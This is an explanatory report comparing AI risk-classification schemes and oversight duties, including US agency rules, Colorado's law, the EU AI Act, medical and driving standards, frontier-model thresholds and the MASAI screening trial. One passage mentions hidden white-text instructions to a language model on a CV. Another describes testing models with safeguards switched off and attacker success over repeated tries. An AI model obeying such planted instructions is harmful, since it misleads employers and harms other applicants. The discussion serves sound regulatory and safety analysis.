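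Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary.

Poor performance does not change a system's class, but it can mean that an agency has to stop using the system. Agencies need a plan to stop using a high-impact system that is not performing well enough, and must abandon it if they cannot reduce the risk properly. The memorandum leaves each agency to decide what level of performance is good enough.

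### When is AI a principal basis?

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) applies the test to recruitment. Scott Kupor heads the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. In OPM's view, software that summarises CVs and compares them with the minimum qualifications is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the application and bases the decision on it. The software is high-impact if officials merely approve what it produces.

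OPM says that human oversight alone does not exempt a system; the official's own reasoning must justify the decision. The same software can therefore change class depending on how an official uses it, for example if the official reviews 20 applications properly on Monday but approves 200 without reading them on Friday. An outsider could discover this only from the records of each decision. OPM tells agencies to keep such records and to check accuracy on samples, especially where a decision would eliminate an applicant.

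The memo applies the same reasoning to software that scores and ranks candidates. The ranking tool described in the previous section is high-risk in the EU even if a recruiter checks every result, but in a US agency it could fall outside the high-impact category if people review its results carefully.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that agencies need not apply the minimum practices to AI that summarizes or recommends while an official makes the decision. A summary or recommendation can strongly influence that official. OPM responds that other rules still apply, including those on validating hiring assessments, veterans' preference and disability. Those rules give applicants some protection, but the high-impact rules are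 what require testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

### How agencies have used the category

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 12% were high-impact, down from roughly 16% in the equivalent categories a year earlier. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not, often because the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, said it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision-making process.

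Her test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover many trivial uses, such as a spelling correction in an official's notes. The evidence on relabelling is also mixed. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact uses into compliance or stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy had relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, exempting them from the requirements. That may have been a reasonable correction for general office software, but the new label alone does not show whether it was.

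The deadline had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and withdrew four others from active use. Agencies hardly used waivers. Some had not published an update, including the Department of Homeland Security, whose Mobile Fortify app lets agents photograph people and search for their faces in a database.

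### South Korea's version

South Korea's AI framework act, in force since January 2026, also uses the term "high-impact", but applies it to companies as well as public bodies. A system qualifies if it is used in a listed area and may significantly affect, or endanger, people's lives, safety or basic rights. The areas include medical devices, drinking water, hiring, loan screening and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations.

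A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm its conclusion. This gives it more certainty than the EU's self-classification. Companies offering high-impact systems must manage risks, prepare explanations of the results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep documents. Because the category depends on the area of use and the possible harm, a system with a low error rate can still be high-impact.

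### Colorado's abandoned risk class

Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI in 2024 but never put it into practice. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops the category (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). As of 20 November 2026, the replacement was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), though a legal challenge by Elon Musk's AI company xAI could delay it.

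The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law excludes content moderation and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review.

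This wording sets a lower threshold than the American federal one, because a score could influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. Human review doesn't automatically exempt a system, although the law firm ZwillGen notes that a company might argue that truly independent review leaves the software with no material influence.

A landlord who uses such software must tell applicants about it beforehand. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the landlord must explain the software's part in the decision and how to ask for more information. The applicant can have incorrect personal data corrected, but the law does not require corrections to "opinions, predictions, scores". The applicant can also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must consider the primary evidence and not defer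 to the software by default.

This describes useful review more precisely than "human in the loop" does. But the review comes after the harm, and only if the applicant asks for it. Developers must disclose known limitations, but a developer that has never measured its error rate may have few to disclose.

The attorney general published interim draft rules in October and said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The Chamber represents businesses that would bear the cost, but its complaint about timing is fair, since the final rules were expected only shortly before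 the law takes effect.

### Medical software

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, proposed classifying medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is used for. The output may be used to diagnose or treat the patient, to guide the next step in care, or only to inform a clinician.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
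|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact. It includes software that analyzes a brain scan to decide on treatment for a stroke. Software that gives a doctor background information about the same patient would be in category II. The matrix separates these two uses, which a label such as "medical image analysis" would combine. National regulators have their own legal classes, and a product's category in the matrix does not by itself determine whether it may be sold.

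Regulators consider measured performance at the next stage, when they review the product. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, it detected the disease in about 87% of people who had a more than mild case and correctly cleared about 90% of those who did not.

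At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the device would find 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 90 of the 900 patients without the disease, so roughly half of all referrals would be unnecessary. The follow-up makes these errors more tolerable. A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm, and a negative result leads to another test in 12 months. The 13 missed patients are at more risk because nobody reviews a negative result in the meantime.

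The authorisation was also limited to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it excluded pregnant patients and those with certain eye treatments or symptoms. The device gives no result if the photographs are not good enough.

Oxipit's ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022, reports on chest X-rays by itself only when it is highly confident that they show nothing abnormal, and leaves all others to a radiologist. The safety of this deferral depends on the discrimination described earlier. If the software were just as confident when it misread an abnormal X-ray as normal, the radiologist would never see that X-ray.

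### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5 by how they divide the work between car and driver.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or helps briefly, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
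| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Takes over when asked |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and can bring the car to safety | Need not take over |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Need not take over |

A driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, which can specify types of road, weather, time of day and speed. A higher level of automation does not mean that a system drives better. A Level 4 shuttle might work only at 20 km/h on one dry campus, while a Level 2 car could help the driver on most of a country's motorways.

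A manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do. A Level 2 system that halved its crash rate would still be Level 2, because the driver would still have to watch the road. Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system at the time of the fatal 2016 crash described earlier, so the driver was supposed to notice the truck that the software missed.

The most difficult change is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. In 2021 German regulators approved a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz for use on suitable motorways at up to 60 km/h. The United Nations regulation behind the approval gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car begins an emergency stop, unless the danger is immediate. In ten seconds, a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h and about 361 metres at 130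 km/h, the limit regulators adopted in a later amendment.

The system must therefore keep driving safely over that distance after it recognises a problem. Evidence that it can do so may persuade regulators to allow higher speeds, although the system remains at level 3. By changing the permitted operating conditions, regulators can respond to performance more precisely than by moving a system up or down a whole class.

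SAE's levels describe the driving task but do not settle who is legally responsible. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control, and the company behind the feature is responsible instead. If the car signals the person to take over, they become responsible again once the allowed time has passed. Authorised vehicles are also expected to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, so choosing an SAE level is not enough for a manufacturer to shift responsibility away from the person in the driving seat.

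### Thresholds for frontier models

*Frontier developers*, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, classify their models by what they can do. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer intends it to help with homework. This classification applies to the whole model, whereas the EU could treat one use of the same model as high-risk and another as minimal risk.

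The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The company tests each model and compares the results with two thresholds. A "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create new ways of causing severe harm, and also requires safeguards during development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide.

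In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A tester might switch off the model's safeguards and let it attack a simulated company network to find out how much harm the safeguards have to prevent.

An AI system's successful attack on an undefended simulated network is weaker evidence of what it could do against a company whose security staff are watching. Tests by an outside body are especially useful because otherwise the developer is judging its own product.

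A model rated "Critical" can still be released, but only with safeguards such as refusing dangerous requests and monitoring accounts. Whether those safeguards work is a separate question from whether the rating is correct.

A model that can do something dangerous only some of the time can be nearly as worrying as one that can do it reliably. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, an attacker using it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.9²⁰). The relevant measure is therefore pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, whereas a hospital needs the system to work every time. A model's failure to show a dangerous ability in a test is also weak evidence of safety, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time.

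### The schemes compared

Better test results move a model into a higher risk class under OpenAI's framework. In the other schemes, they mostly affect whether and where someone may use a system, rather than its class.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Evidence used | Can measured performance change the class? | Human role required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A system's intended purpose | The provider's documents and sales material | Rarely, though weak safeguards can bring an image generator under a ban | Oversight of high-risk systems |
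| Canada's assessment | An automation project | Officials' answers to a questionnaire | Indirectly, through answers about data and performance | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A use of AI by a federal agency | The AI's part in a decision and the decision's effects | No, but poor performance can end the use | Suitable oversight, and appeals where appropriate |
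| South Korea's framework act | A system in a listed area | The area and the possible harm | No | Human supervision |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Software that influences certain decisions | How the output affects the outcome | No | Review on request after an unfavourable decision, where commercially reasonable |
| Medical regulators' matrix | A medical use of software | The patient's condition and the role of the output | No, but it affects whether regulators authorise the product | None set by the matrix; regulators decide for each product |
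| SAE driving levels | A driving feature | The manufacturer's design | No, but it can widen the permitted conditions | Supervision at Levels 1 and 2, taking over on request at Level 3 |
| OpenAI's framework | A whole model | Tests of dangerous abilities | Yes, greater ability raises the class | Company leaders approve the safeguards |

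## What a high-risk system must show before and during use

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, the provider gathers the evidence, checks it against the Act and declares that the system complies, without any authority reviewing it first. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, has further duties. The rules do not apply to the listed uses until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well the rules work.

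| Step | Who is responsible | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Finding foreseeable harms, reducing them and testing the system |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Provider | Using data that suit the purpose, and looking for bias |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Provider | Recording how the system works and why it complies |
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider builds it in, deployer keeps the logs | Recording events automatically while the system runs |
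| Instructions (Article 13) | Provider | Explaining the system's abilities and limits to the deployer |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider makes it possible, deployer assigns people | Letting people notice problems and overrule the system |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Provider | Reaching an "appropriate" level |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Provider, sometimes with an outside body | Checking that the system meets the requirements |
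| Registration (Article 49) | Provider, and deployers that are public authorities | Entering the system or its use in an EU database |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 26, 72 and 73) | Both | Watching for problems and reporting serious ones |

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

*Article 9* requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse. The provider must remove or reduce these risks through design where it can, add safeguards against the rest, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must repeat this process throughout the system's life. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", initially by the provider.

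Before sale, the provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined in advance and that are "appropriate to the intended purpose". The provider cannot lower a threshold after a bad result, but it can choose an easy one at the start. A regulator could object that the threshold does not suit the system's purpose.

The data rules cover the data used to train, validate and test a system, or only the test data if development involves no training. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, also lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Providers must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

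### Accuracy without a fixed pass mark

*Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical thresholds. According to *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

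Lawmakers had good reason not to set a single accuracy figure, because none could suit both lift doors and credit scores. But the state of the art is a poor standard when every product performs badly. Suppose half of all new employees leave within a year, and the best tool on the market predicts who will leave with 60% accuracy. A tool with 59% accuracy is close to the state of the art, but only nine percentage points better than tossing a coin. Article 15 does not settle whether either tool is accurate enough for rejecting applicants, though a regulator could still decide that neither is.

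Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to faults and inconsistencies, for instance by having a backup. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must control feedback loops. For example, a hiring tool that learned from which candidates recruiters chose from its shortlists would gradually reinforce its own selection patterns. The cybersecurity rules cover deliberate attacks, such as an applicant hiding instructions to a language model in white text on a CV.

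These terms are difficult to turn into tests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect them with the concepts that machine-learning researchers use, partly to help the people writing standards. "Consistently", for example, could mean that a system gives the same answer on repeated runs or that its average accuracy stays the same from month to month, and a system can do the second without doing the first.

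Providers can declare accuracy most easily for perception tasks such as face search, because a laboratory with suitable photographs can repeat the test at the same threshold and gallery size.

### What the standards are meant to supply

Harmonised standards are technical documents meant to turn the Act's general requirements into working methods. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies to write them. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only once the Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

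Only one standard, EN 18286, has taken legal effect so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to develop, document and maintain its systems. A company could follow those procedures carefully and still sell an inaccurate product. Standards still to come include those on risk management, logging and cybersecurity.

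Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidelines from May deal only with classification, and that guidance on complying with the requirements would follow.

Whoever writes the standards will strongly influence what "appropriate" means. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed. A standard can more easily specify how to measure errors than how many are acceptable, because the acceptable number depends on the errors' consequences and who bears them.

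### Which systems need an outside assessor

A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. *Article 43* determines when a provider needs one.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Listed uses outside biometrics, such as hiring, credit scoring and predicting reoffending | The provider alone |
| Listed biometric uses, such as remote face identification | The provider alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, otherwise a notified body |
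| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

If a biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority (the public regulator) takes the place of the notified body.

Most of the standards don't exist yet, so a company selling a face identification system today would need an outside body to assess it. A company selling software that ranks job applicants could assess the software itself, although its accuracy is much harder to establish. The Act requires outside assessment only for some of the systems that are easiest to test. The Commission can extend this requirement to the other listed uses, but must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

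Under *Annex VII*, the outside assessor examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. The assessor mostly reviews documents but can run tests if the provider's own are unsatisfactory. Once the system passes, whether the assessor or the provider did the assessment, the provider signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. When a ranking tool carries the mark, its vendor has usually done the assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

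### What overseers must be able to do

*Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, reverse a result and stop the system with a button. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

A stop button matters less for a ranking tool than for a machine, because a recruiter can ignore the ranking. Noticing the tool's mistakes is harder. If the screen shows only the top 20 of 500 applicants, the recruiter cannot see that the tool has wrongly ranked a strong candidate 300th. A provider could design the tool to also give the recruiter a random sample of lower-ranked applications to read.

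The two-person check on remote face identification has a wide exception. EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to arrest or detention, but not in a private stadium.

Police still face other limits under *Article 26*. To search recorded footage for a suspect, they generally need approval, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. They do not need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime, and most of the American wrongful arrests described earlier began with this kind of identification. But they may never base a decision that harms someone legally on the match alone.

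For every high-risk system, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart when asked for evidence of this. A chart can show that a recruiter has the authority to overrule a ranking, but not whether they have time to read the applications.

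### Duties once the system is in use

Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Any input data they control must be relevant and representative. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help decide about them. Public authorities may not use a system that should be in the EU database but isn't.

Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. These deployers must describe who may be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and how to complain, and send the results to the regulator. A city council that ranks applicants with AI must therefore do this assessment, but a supermarket using the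 same tool does not have to. Article 27 does not require a deployer to abandon a system because of the results.

Providers must plan how they will collect evidence from actual use, and the Commission must publish a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. A deployer that has reason to think a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator.

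*Article 73* sets deadlines for providers to report serious incidents. They normally have 15 days from when they or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must then investigate, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

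Serious-incident reports work better for lift accidents than for bad hiring decisions. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so unlawful discrimination by a tool that ranks job applicants could qualify. But if the tool discriminates slightly at each of 40 employers, each employer may have too few applicants to notice the pattern. A provider that pooled their results might find it.

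### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human involvement, give their view and contest the decision.

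In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, which would not reveal how it weighted the information behind the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

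The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people would often get no explanation of the score, because the lender usually could not explain it and the agency that could would not have to.

By the same reasoning, if an employer opens only the top 20 files, the ranking could be the real decision about 480 applicants, even though a recruiter chooses whom to interview. Extending the ruling this way is plausible but uncertain, because the case concerned credit and the court did not define how much reliance is "strong". An employer can also break the GDPR through how it uses a tool that meets every requirement of the AI Act.

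### A language model that ranks applicants

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) works through the requirements for a recruitment system built on another company's language model. The researchers developed a checklist with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The system they consider extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores how well each applicant matches the job and produces a shortlist, but a recruiter makes the final decision.

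The checklist breaks Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation annex into 94 items and 488 questions. One question is which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. To answer it, the provider could remove one item at a time from a CV and record how the score changes. If deleting the name of a university lowers the score as much as deleting five years of experience, the provider needs to explain why the name has such a large effect.

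The table below divides the work into what a tester could measure and what someone has to decide.

| Requirement | What can be tested | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Whether the system meets the thresholds set in advance | Which thresholds to set, and what risk is acceptable |
| Data quality | Which languages, CV formats and groups the test data cover | Which qualities make someone a good candidate |
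| Documentation | Whether every required element is there | Whether the reasons for the scoring method are convincing |
| Logging | Whether the logs can be used to reconstruct a past ranking | Which patterns should trigger an alert |
| Instructions | Whether they give accuracy figures and known limits | Whether a recruiter could understand them |
| Human oversight | Whether recruiters catch errors planted in the rankings | How much training and time is enough |
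| Accuracy and robustness | Whether scores change between runs or when the prompt changes | What counts as a correct ranking, and how often it must be correct |

In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticised the Act for not defining fairness in a measurable way. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A tool that shortlists 20 qualified men and 10 qualified women gives qualified applicants of both sexes the same 50% chance, but it shortlists men twice as often as women overall. Testers can calculate both rates, but the Act does not say which one should be equal for men and women. Teodorescu and colleagues propose that companies publish several such measures and have them audited.

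The vendor of the recruitment system is legally responsible for compliance but may know little about the model inside it. According to Punzi and colleagues, the model's supplier only has to give the vendor a general description of the model, while the details of its design and training go to the authorities. A voluntary EU code of practice adds little. The Act does require a written agreement between vendor and supplier on the information and technical access the vendor needs. But when the paper was written, the Commission's AI Office had not published the template terms it is supposed to draft, and a small vendor has little power to negotiate its own.

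The vendor can still test the model's inputs and outputs. It can also keep using a fixed version of the model if the supplier allows it, and repeat its tests before switching to a new one. An openly available model allows more kinds of analysis, though its inner workings remain hard to interpret. The checklist has not been tried in a working recruitment system, so it is better evidence of how much there is to document than of whether the documents would satisfy a regulator.

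### What a declared accuracy figure is worth

Suppose a vendor shows its own panel of recruiters 1,000 pairs of applicants and asks which person in each pair is better. The vendor's ranking tool picks the same person as the panel in 900 pairs, so the vendor declares an accuracy of 90% in the instructions. A customer's recruiters then judge the same pairs and make the same choice as the panel in only 750.

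The tool's agreement with the customer could range from 65% to 85%. It is 85% if all 100 of the tool's disagreements with the panel are among the customer's 250, because the tool and the customer then make the same choice in those 100 pairs, and 65% if none are. The declared 90% is true, but the customer cannot tell from it how well the tool matches the customer's own judgement. Neither the panel's opinion nor the customer's shows who would have done the job better.

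The vendor could also improve the figure by testing only pairs on which its panel was unanimous, since these are likely to be the easy ones. Article 15 requires the provider to declare relevant metrics but does not mention disagreement among the people who supplied the answers. Publishing the panel's rate of agreement and the number of difficult cases left out would make the figure much more informative.

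### Protection when the right answer is disputed

Defenders of the Act can reply that its protection depends on more than one accuracy figure, because the documentation should also show where the test labels came from. The recruitment checklist, for example, includes questions about how the provider chose the people who labelled the test data and whether they had varied perspectives. A regulator or court can then challenge a test if, for example, three employees from one office labelled all the data.

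Several useful tests also work without an agreed right answer. If a tool accepts an applicant called Emily and rejects an otherwise identical application from Lakisha, at least one of the decisions is wrong, whoever deserves the job. The same is true if the tool's decision changes when the order of two CVs changes.

Applicants can contest some mistakes too. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitles people to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. The case concerned an Austrian customer whom a telephone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. An applicant could use such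 an explanation to prove that the software had read four years of experience as four months.

This reply is convincing in cases of discrimination or factual error. It is less convincing for an applicant who learns only that others scored higher, or who complains after eight months, when the employer may have deleted the logs. Monitoring is also incomplete, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

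A tool that ranked people by the last digit of their application number would give the same result on every run, ignore names and probably treat men and women alike. Anyone who read its documentation would immediately see that the rule was indefensible. A language model's reasons for a score are much harder to work out, so a model that was nearly as useless could still have documentation that looked acceptable. Testing with clear-cut cases, such as the pairs of CVs that Castleman and colleagues built so that one candidate was better qualified, would reveal a tool that cannot recognise relevant qualifications. It would not show whether the tool can choose well between two good candidates.

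## How human oversight works in practice

Few organisations can afford to have a person check everything an AI system does, so they have to choose which cases the system decides alone and which it hands to a person. Handing a case to a person is called *deferral*.

### When to refer a case

Referring a case is worthwhile if:

review cost + (reviewer's chance of error × cost of an error) < system's chance of error × cost of an error

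Suppose a wrong decision on a claim costs an insurer €1,000, a review costs €20, and the reviewer gets 5% of claims wrong. Each reviewed claim costs €70 on average, with €20 for the reviewer's time and €50 for the remaining errors. If the AI system decides a claim alone, the average cost is €1,000 times its chance of error, so the insurer should send claims to the reviewer when that chance exceeds 7%.

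If an error cost €10,000, the threshold would fall to 5.2%. It cannot fall below 5%, because the reviewer would then be more likely than the system to make a mistake.

The rule assumes that the system's confidence is well calibrated. If the system estimates a 3% chance of error on claims it gets wrong 10% of the time, the insurer will let it decide claims that a person should review. The reviewer's 5% error rate also has to hold for the referred claims, which tend to be the hardest. If the reviewer gets 15% of those wrong, the threshold rises to 17%.

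The rule also assumes that reviewers reach their own conclusions, which is often unrealistic because someone who sees the system's answer first may just agree with it. Suppose a reviewer corrects only one in ten of the system's errors and introduces no new ones. The review then prevents a tenth of the expected loss, so it is worthwhile only when the system's chance of error exceeds 20%.

Errors also differ in severity. A missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up appointment, so a hospital would have to assess the harm from each separately.

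### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that software can safely take over part of a person's work comes from breast screening. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden tested whether software could choose which mammograms needed a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

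In the mammography screening described by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they saw the software's marks on suspicious areas only when they switched them on at the end of the reading. The software failed on 342 examinations, which radiologists read in the usual way.

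*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final results. They cover *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

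| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial mainly tested whether dropping most of the second readings would cause more cancers to be missed. The researchers had decided in advance that the interval cancer rate with AI should be no more than 20% above the standard rate. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026)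 reported the 12% as a reduction due to AI, but chance could easily explain the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it.

The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others would probably have been found later, at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade *in situ* cancers, the kind most associated with unnecessary treatment. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

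The radiologists often overruled the software. The software marked 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists' instructions were to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of them.

The single human reading of lower-scoring examinations also mattered. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined past mammograms from Norway's screening programme and found that the software version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. A clinic that let the software clear everything below 10 by itself would therefore have missed about one in eight of these cancers. A newer version gave 93.5% of them a score of 10.

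MASAI's researchers wanted the risk score to influence the radiologists, so that they would raise fewer false alarms over low-risk images and look harder at high-risk ones. The radiologists were therefore not independent in the sense that the cost rule assumes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader that could send a case to a group discussion. This arrangement keeps the radiologists' judgement independent but saves them no reading time.

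The MASAI trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI product. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so clinics with less experienced staff cannot assume they will get the same results. The researchers also had no data on race or ethnicity. Many Swedish regions have already begun introducing AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

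### Catching errors in decisions about people

Some of the first experiments on oversight of predictive algorithms used pretrial risk scores. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who also saw an algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge the algorithm's accuracy. Its predictions also affected their estimates differently for Black and White defendants.

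Results from courts are not much more encouraging than those from online participants, who are a poor substitute for judges. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same risk score. Later experiments found that seeing a score made people give more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

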